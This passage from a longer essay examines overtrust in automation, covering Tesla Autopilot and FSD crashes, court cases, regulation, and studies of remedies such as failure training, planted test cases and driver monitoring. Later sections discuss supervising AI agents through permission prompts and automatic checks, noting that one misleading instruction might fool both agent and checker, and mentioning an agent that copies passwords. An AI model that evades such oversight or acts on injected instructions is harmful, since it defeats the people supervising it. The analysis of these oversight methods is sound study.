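Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers American football team, had used Tesla's Autopilot for nine years when he hit another car in Palo Alto on 14 July 2026. He suffered a concussion and several broken bones. The only account of his beliefs is his own. He said he was travelling at about 20 miles an hour on Autopilot when he reached behind his seat for his phone (Dubow, *49ers coach Kyle Shanahan plans to coach the exhibition opener*, 2026).

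In the San Francisco 49ers' transcript *Head Coach Kyle Shanahan Press Conference* (2026), Shanahan says that on Autopilot at the speed he was going, "I honestly have zero worries," and that he has "so much trust in that stuff." He didn't know whether the system had malfunctioned or he had accidentally switched it off while turning around.

Some later reports are more definite. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that he said he had wrongly assumed the system was engaged, which he didn't say in the team's transcript. If he switched the system off by accident, he had a false belief about its mode. If it stayed on and failed to prevent the crash, he had overestimated what it could do. Either way, "zero worries" was too much trust. The two mistakes call for different remedies, but nobody can tell which one he made without the car's data.

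The driver's nine years of experience with Autopilot were weak evidence about rare events. If he drove 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot without a crash, then by the rule of three the true crash rate could still be as high as one per 30,000 miles. American drivers overall have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. The nine years also covered many versions of the software. Most importantly, he said that he wouldn't normally take his eyes off the road, so he had little evidence of how the car would manage when he did.

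ESPN's *Kyle Shanahan says car crash was his fault, accident report was wrong* (2026) describes how Shanahan took responsibility for the crash, correcting a police collision report that had blamed the 21-year-old woman driving the other car. His account is more believable because he accepts blame instead of excusing himself, but he was explaining his state of mind more than three weeks later, after a concussion.

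### The crash near Katy, Texas

A driver's statement can also be misleading. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house near Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode, meaning Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a partial automation system that also handles city streets.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026), the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. From his statement alone, an analyst might have counted the crash as a case of overtrust in automation.

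That doesn't prove he was lying. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator can override the automatic speed control without turning off the whole system, so his statement could be partly true. Drivers also sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and then believe the car sped up by itself. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) says that investigators blamed the driver, but a preliminary report contains only early facts. The NTSB determines a probable cause later and doesn't assign blame.

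### What the US regulator found about Autopilot

Individual crashes can't show whether false beliefs are a common problem. In a three-year investigation that closed in April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

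| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse. Shanahan's second explanation, that he switched the system off by accident, is also plausible, given the 111 crashes that followed an unintended switch-off.

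The evidence for the gap is indirect. The 211 collisions show that many drivers weren't paying enough attention, but drivers can look away for reasons other than expecting too much of the car. For example, a driver may know the risk and read a message anyway. The unintended switch-offs are better evidence of false beliefs, since a driver who doesn't steer after switching off the automated steering presumably thinks it is still on.

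NHTSA was still investigating Tesla in late 2026. When it closed the Autopilot case, it opened another to examine whether Tesla's 2023 recall had worked. SentiSense's *Shanahan Crash and NHTSA Escalation Renew Scrutiny of Tesla Autopilot* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of Full Self-Driving to the engineering analysis stage, which can lead to a recall. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Campbell reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) that NHTSA was separately examining the Katy crash.

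### The Benavides verdict

Courts have to decide who should pay when a driver relies too much on a car's automation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

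McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he was overriding Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it.

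Tesla appealed, and in July several groups filed briefs supporting it, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the compensation is taken as $42.6 million, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending; its latest entry is dated 9 July.

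### The driver's fault and the maker's

Those who blame drivers argue that drivers know the rules and that only they can choose to look up from their phones. The owner's manual for the Mountain View car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features. Drivers had to accept a notice about keeping their hands on the wheel before enabling automatic steering, and the car repeated the instruction each time they switched it on. Shanahan blamed himself for his own crash, saying that it is "always your fault" whether or not Autopilot is on.

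Business groups also object to the Benavides verdict on legal grounds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says it would require car makers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Makers might also hold back features that prevent crashes if they had to pay whenever customers ignored instructions.

The opposing view is that makers can predict how drivers will adapt and should design for it. Dobbe endorses Leveson's principle that operator error is a product of the operator's environment, so reducing error means changing that environment. He also cites Elish's warning that front-line operators can be blamed for wider failures they have little control over. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), an essay about crashing his own Tesla, Krikorian argues that a nearly perfect system makes drivers less vigilant, and that the data it records often helps to hold them legally responsible.

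Tesla had some warning before the Mountain View crash. In 2016 a driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the system and that its design had allowed this. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the agency responded in 2017 by urging car makers to monitor drivers' engagement effectively and to prevent the use of partial automation in conditions it wasn't designed for. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla changed its software to give earlier warnings to hold the wheel, a change it could presumably have made before the crash.

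A car maker is not necessarily responsible for a crash just because it could predict the driver's behavior. Makers can predict that some customers will speed, but few people would hold them responsible for every speeding crash. The argument for holding the maker responsible is stronger for partial automation because the product itself makes inattention easier, and drivers come to believe it is safe after it has worked well for months. That experience can make a warning in the manual less convincing. The argument is strongest where the maker could have reduced the danger cheaply.

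The Asiana crew's false belief came largely from their training and from unclear manuals, so it seems unfair to put most of the blame for it on them, though they were still responsible for watching their speed. The Mountain View driver, by contrast, knew about the fault from experience and had more opportunity to protect himself. Even so, a better monitoring system might have saved him.

Drivers' consent to the risk also matters less when someone else dies. Benavides Leon, the pedestrian in Tempe and the woman in Katy had not accepted any terms of use, and a maker can't claim that its warnings to drivers reached them.

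The Benavides jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and the rest to Tesla. Dividing responsibility seems sensible, even if the appeal court changes the shares. The verdict also contradicts Carscoops' statement that only the driver is liable for a crash with this kind of system.

### What accident reports can't show

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects what looks important to them. During the approach, a green HOLD on a display was one of many things competing for the pilots' attention, though it seems hard to miss after a crash. Dobbe describes how hindsight draws attention to what an operator did wrong and away from what seemed logical at the time. The Asiana investigators partly corrected for this by asking pilots who hadn't crashed what they believed. Investigators of car crashes could also ask owners of the same model.

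Reports of crashes also leave out uneventful use. Suppose that drivers were looking at their phones in 60 of 100 crashes with partial automation on. If drivers look at their phones for 20 per cent of the time the system is on, crashes are six times as frequent during phone use as at other times. If they do so for 60 per cent of the time, crashes are equally frequent with and without phone use. The crash reports would be the same in both cases. Information about uneventful use is rarely available, but the Mountain View driver's phone provided some, because it recorded use of the game on four earlier mornings that week when he got to work safely. The same information is missing for NHTSA's 956 crashes, as nobody knows how many other drivers trusted Autopilot just as much and came to no harm.

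People's accounts of their beliefs can also change when others retell them. Informa Markets reports that the Asiana pilot was "astonished" in the simulator to see the aircraft protect its own speed. FlightGlobal reports that he was "astonished" that the autothrottle didn't maintain speed on the real approach. He may have said both, but only the first describes how he came to trust the feature.

Better records would help investigators, but the NTSB notes that American law doesn't require cars to record how their automation was operating. The manufacturer often has the best evidence. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that killed a teacher in Batavia while turning left. Tesla's data showed that the car's driver assistance was on, and Tesla has the video of the crash.

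## What keeps users' beliefs accurate and their use safe

Accident investigators often recommend remedies such as better driver monitoring, but researchers can only tell whether a remedy works by comparing people who get it with people who don't. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) covers 96 publications that tested ways of matching people's trust to a system's abilities. All the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so they give little idea of how long an effect lasts in someone's own car or at work.

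The main remedies act on different parts of the cycle of belief and use.

| Part of the cycle | Remedy | Clearest effect | How long researchers followed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Letting people experience failures in training | More people notice the first missed alarm | The same day |
| Feedback | Displaying the system's limits | Some knowledge improves, driving changes little | Three weekly sessions |
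| Attention | Planting test cases | More detections, but more false alarms | Mostly single sessions |
| Reliance | Asking for an answer before showing the AI's | People accept less wrong advice | One session |
| Reliance | Monitoring drivers | Eyes stay on the road | About half an hour |
| The task | Sending fewer, more serious alerts | People act on more of them | No follow-up of individuals |

### Failures in training

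Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) tested whether people watch a system more closely after seeing it fail than after only being told that it could fail. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults for half of the students, and never failed for the rest.

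The students then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. When it didn't report the tenth, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard about failures missed the fault until the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures. The students who had experienced failures had also been looking up information more often while the aid reported no faults (19 times a minute, compared with 14).

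When the aid stayed silent again three faults later, the gap almost vanished (22 and 18 per cent). One missed alarm during the test had apparently taught the students what the others had learned in training. The benefit of failure training is therefore that people experience their first failure where it does no harm, which matters for drivers because a first failure on the road could cause a crash.

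However, the effect of training was limited to the kind of failure the students had experienced. Those who had experienced missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and both groups looked up about 60 per cent of the relevant readings. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to see that it was wrong. In a companion experiment with Hüper, participants who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms.

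People may therefore need to experience a failure of each function they supervise. If this is also true of AI agents, a programmer who has seen an agent write bad code may read its code more carefully but still not read its commands. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This conclusion fits the students' acceptance of the wrong diagnosis but seems too strong for missed alarms, which the review also counts as automation bias.

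Only 23 students completed the experiment, and they took the test on the same day as the training. Their extra watchfulness didn't fade over the first nine faults. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found, in *Misuse of automation*, that failures affect people more strongly than correct advice does, which is some reason to expect the watchfulness to last. But nobody in these experiments used the aid for months without trouble, which is when people's checking tends to decline.

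Trainers also have to show a reliable system failing more often than it really does. If an aid fails once in 200 uses, a trainee would need about 600 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A trainer can instead demonstrate two failures in ten uses, but the trainee may then conclude that the aid fails a fifth of the time and stop using it. Trainers could avoid this by using the demonstrations to show what a failure looks like and telling trainees the true failure rate.

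### Displays of uncertainty and system limits

Unlike training, a display can warn people while they are using a system. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty pilots fly a simulator in icy conditions with an aid that recommended how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence level, updated throughout the flight. Pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

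Results for drivers are mixed. In a simulator study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), drivers who were shown the car's confidence level took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away more could be sensible if the display accurately shows when it is safe to do so, but it is dangerous if the display can show high confidence when the car is wrong.

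In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) followed about forty drivers through three weekly simulator sessions. Everyone read a tutorial on the system's limits. Half then drove with a basic display that showed only which functions were on. For the other half, a cloud on the instrument panel grew and turned from yellow to red as the system neared a limit, and a message explained why and what to do. The car also played descending notes and shook the steering wheel when it handed back control. In each half-hour test drive, the system encountered twenty situations involving bends, traffic jams, fog or worn lane markings, and handed back control in four of them.

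Drivers with the fuller display knew more about two of the limits. They scored 6.2 out of 10 for accuracy on whether the system could handle any bend, compared with 4.3 for the other drivers. They scored 3.8, compared with 2.0, on whether the car could always brake to match the vehicle ahead, so even they leaned towards the wrong answer. The two groups did not clearly differ on the other ten questions, and with twelve questions in all, one clear difference could easily arise by chance.

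Drivers with the fuller display drove better after the system disengaged only in fog, where they stayed about 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 43 for the other drivers. They did no better in bends, in traffic jams or where the lane markings had disappeared. Practice helped more in some of these situations. Where the markings had disappeared, drivers' average distance from the centre fell from 1.42 metres on the first test drive to 1.07 on the last, whichever display they had.

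Yet the median rise in trust was one point on a ten-point scale with the fuller display and zero with the basic one. Some of that extra trust may be reasonable, because a car that warns of its limits is easier to supervise. But drivers may also have come to trust the car more without getting much better at taking over from it. The advantage in fog was as large in the first session as in the last, two weeks later. The display was on throughout, so the experiment can't show whether drivers learned anything they would keep without it.

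*Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, by Manser, Campbell and colleagues, found little benefit from a simpler warning. The 48 participants made four drives in simulated cars more automated than those on sale at the time. Half of the participants had an icon that turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, when the car had trouble with something such as faded lane lines or a motorcycle. The warning had some advantages when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, but overall the drivers who had it understood the system no better than the others and trusted it about the same. They didn't have to do anything in response to the warning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

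A training video was more effective than the warning. After drivers watched it, their average score on questions about the system rose from 43.5 to 60.7 per cent, though about half of that gain came from questions about how to operate the system rather than what it can't do.

A display can warn only of trouble that the system detects. Suppose the aid that fails once in 200 uses marks 5 per cent of its answers as uncertain, and these include four fifths of its failures. Over 2,000 uses, someone who checks only the marked answers makes 100 checks and can catch eight of the ten failures. That is most of the failures for little effort, but the other two are unmarked, and the user will not learn of them unless they cause visible harm. The user may therefore come to believe that unmarked answers are always right.

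### Planted test cases

Airports deal with rare failures by testing screeners with artificial threats. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The software then identifies the image as a test, whether the screener reported it or missed it.

The practice makes sense because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

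In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues traced most of this effect to how ready people were to say they had found something. When targets were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Making targets more common reverses both changes. Planted cases may therefore make screeners readier to report a threat without making them better at telling threats from harmless objects.

A standard model of detection, with invented numbers, illustrates the possible downside of this. Suppose a screener stops a bag only when fairly sure it contains a threat, and catches 50 per cent of threats while wrongly stopping 2.3 per cent of harmless bags. If the same screener stops bags on weaker suspicion, with no change in eyesight or skill, the rates rise to 84 per cent of threats and 16 per cent of harmless bags. Among 1,000 harmless bags, needless searches rise from 23 to 159. An airport may accept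 the extra searches to catch a bomb, but a programmer who rejected 16 per cent of an agent's harmless commands would probably switch off the approval prompts.

Wolfe and colleagues also found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, kept people's detection higher during later stretches when targets were rare and they got no feedback. This suggests that employers could test people in occasional short sessions instead of planting cases all day. But those stretches were short, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would need a refresher.

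Planted cases can also be used to estimate how many real failures a person misses. The user described earlier noticed only twelve of an aid's 50 failures in 10,000 uses and had no way of knowing about the rest. If the maker plants 40 failures and the user catches ten, the user learns that they notice about one failure in four. They can then multiply the twelve real failures they noticed by four to estimate a total of 48, close to the actual 50.

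That estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted failures resemble real ones. If planted commands always delete a folder, people may learn to look for deletions and miss an agent that copies passwords. Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, used a planted command to measure each tester's attention once. Giving users regular feedback on planted commands might also improve their attention, but the experiment didn't test that.

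### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Planted cases keep people looking, but someone can look carefully at an AI's answer and still be swayed by it. One remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether delaying an AI's suggestion makes people less likely to follow it when it is wrong. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to choose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it. As a group, the people who faced these obstacles followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.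 The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

Later work suggests that answering before seeing an AI's advice makes people rely on the AI less, even when it is right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

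Whether answering before seeing the AI's answer improves people's decisions depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, people who see the AI's answer first accept it in 80 per cent of disagreements where it is right and 60 per cent where it is wrong, and that answering first lowers these figures to 65 and 40 per cent. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, people who see its answer first get 68 right, and people who answer first get about 64. If the AI is right in only 40, they get 56 and 62 right, respectively. With these figures, answering first helps only when the AI is right in fewer than about 57 per cent of disagreements.

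Buçinca and colleagues tested each participant in a single session, so it isn't known whether people would eventually start entering a careless first answer just to see the AI's. Answering first also doesn't necessarily correct people's beliefs. In Holland and colleagues' colour-judging experiment, participants always answered before seeing the advice, and their trust still didn't follow the aid's reliability.

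Making a judgment before seeing the system's answer is more practical in some jobs than in others. A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, which adds a few minutes. A programmer who wrote the code first would have no reason to use an agent, but could list the files it ought to change and then compare that list with what it did.

### Driver monitoring and lockouts

Car makers monitor whether drivers are watching the road, and cameras do this better than sensors in the steering wheel. In tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2022, cars with cameras warned inattentive drivers about 50 seconds sooner than cars that relied on steering-wheel sensors.

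A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car with highly reliable automation on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The automation did not avoid the object, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit it while looking at it.

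Half an hour of good performance had apparently led those drivers to expect the car to deal with it, despite the reminders. Monitoring therefore seems to prevent distraction much better than it prevents false beliefs. It is still worth having, because a driver looking at a phone can't respond to hazards.

Some cars also lock drivers out of the automation for the rest of a trip if they ignore the reminders. A lockout gives drivers who know the rule a reason to follow it, but drivers who misunderstand the system learn little from it unless the car explains what went wrong. Evidence on the effect of lockouts is limited. The Tesla drivers who learned the timing of the reminders mostly avoided lockouts, but one driver received most of the lockouts, so the first few evidently did little to deter that driver. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how often drivers would have ignored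 the reminders if there had been no penalty.

### Fewer requests, or an automatic check

Reminders and tests try to make people better at supervising. Designers can instead change the job so that it needs less supervision.

Doctors override most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about harmful combinations of drugs. Hospitals have long had this problem, and AI agents now have it with permission prompts. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital's software displayed every warning in the same way. The other's blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the doctor for moderate ones and displayed warnings about minor ones without interrupting.

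Doctors acted on 29 per cent of the interrupting warnings at the hospital that sorted them, compared with 10 per cent at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent. At the first hospital, the software didn't let doctors continue after one of these warnings without cancelling one of the drugs, so the 100 per cent doesn't show that they paid closer attention. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways. But doctors could override moderate warnings at both hospitals, and the gap for those warnings fits the idea that people pay more attention to warnings that are rarer and more serious.

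An AI agent could likewise interrupt only for actions that are hard to undo. If eight actions in 1,000 are irreversible, a programmer would see eight prompts instead of 1,000 and would have time to spend a minute on each. The software would have to recognise those actions correctly, which is difficult because a harmless-looking script can delete files.

Another option is to let an automatic check approve or block each action. One objection is that users must then decide how far to trust the check rather than the agent. They will see it fail even less often than the agent, so their beliefs about it will rest on even weaker evidence.

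Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a user who reads the prompts stops 14 per cent of the dangerous ones, about the proportion that the testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and the user lets 86 of them through. A check that stops 90 per cent lets ten through, even if the user reads none of the commands.

But the user now faces an uncaught dangerous action only once in 10,000 actions. After 10,000 actions, 37 per cent of users will have faced none, and some will conclude that the check catches everything. They may then give the agent access to more valuable files or let it attempt riskier work. If the number of dangerous actions rises by a factor of more than 8.6, the advantage over reading prompts disappears. A smaller rise could also cancel the advantage if each failure did more harm.

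So the objection identifies a real danger, but it doesn't show that a check is useless. Users can't learn a check's failure rate from ordinary work, but its maker can measure it by running the check on thousands of planted cases. Users would still need to be told the results, and makers have an interest in presenting them favourably, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing. Testers should also look for failures that the agent and the check share. If both use similar language models, the same misleading instruction might fool both, and the check would do worst where the agent most needs it.

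### Repairing trust after a failure

When a system fails, its maker usually wants users to come back. Restoring users' trust helps them if they lost more of it than the failure warranted, but harms them if the failure showed that the system was worse than they had thought.

The construction robot's apology and sad face recovered nearly half of the lost trust, even though an apology carries no information about whether a system will fail again. Repeated failures seem to limit how much trust words can restore. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness, and denial worked worst.

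Explanations can help users if they show when a system is likely to fail. After the Ulm participants heard that large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors, they could have watched more closely near white lorries and relaxed elsewhere. But an explanation can also reassure people without helping them. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), people used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted. A plausible reason for past errors may make people feel they understand a system, although they still can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

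Demonstrated improvement is the best reason to trust a system again, but demonstrating it can take a long time. Suppose an aid used to fail once in 200 uses and its maker says a new version fails less often. By the rule of three, a user needs about 600 checked uses without a failure to have good evidence for that claim. The maker can show much sooner that the new version handles the case that went wrong, but the new version may still make new errors in other cases, as the experiments on updates showed.

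### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024), in force since September 2024, sets conditions for approving new types of partially automated car. According to its introduction, the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it always to work and to supervise it less. Cars must therefore monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road or both, warn those who don't, and stop if a driver doesn't respond.

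According to the regulation, current monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", which is looking at the road but not thinking about it. This matters because drivers can watch the road and still hit an obstacle, as some did in Victor and colleagues' experiment. Makers must also supply educational material, although, as the regulation notes, nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand it. Makers shouldn't advertise a system using terms that national authorities consider misleading.

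Regulators have been considering changes that would rely more on monitoring drivers' eyes and less on checking that their hands are on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists an April proposal to let cars omit the request to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. A UN working party also agreed a draft set of wider amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stronger rules on driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to full automation.

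The European Union's AI Act applies to a much wider range of work. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Providers must also enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

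None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in education, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

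In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to make users aware of automation bias as a duty only to tell them it exists. They argue that the Act should require more, because it says that oversight must be effective. They also point out that the Act places the duty on the provider, while the employer who uses the system controls workload, training and other causes of the bias. For example, an interface designer can't do much for a clerk who has 30 seconds for each case.

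The Berlin experiment with the spacecraft simulation is close to a direct test of notification. The researchers told every student that the aid might fail and warned them to check it, yet 80 per cent of those who received only this warning missed the first silent fault. The instructions in Victor and colleagues' experiment did not reliably prevent crashes either. Neither experiment compared a warning with no warning, so warnings may do some good. But a notice alone evidently leaves most of the problem unsolved, even though the students had received theirs only hours earlier, whereas an employee might have read one a year ago.

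A duty to be aware could still change behaviour if regulators judged it by results, but Laux and Ruschemeier explain why judging it that way would be hard. A single bad decision seldom shows that someone relied too much on an AI, and people often disagree about what the right decision was. In their example, a recruiter using AI invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. This falls short of the AI provider's fairness threshold, but the recruiter may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind either of them to that threshold.

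Planted test cases would avoid part of this difficulty, because the tester knows the right answer beforehand and can collect many decisions from each person. An employer could insert applications for which the AI's recommendation is plainly wrong and record how often staff overrule it. The employer would also need to include applications for which the recommendation is right, since staff could otherwise pass the test by overruling every recommendation.
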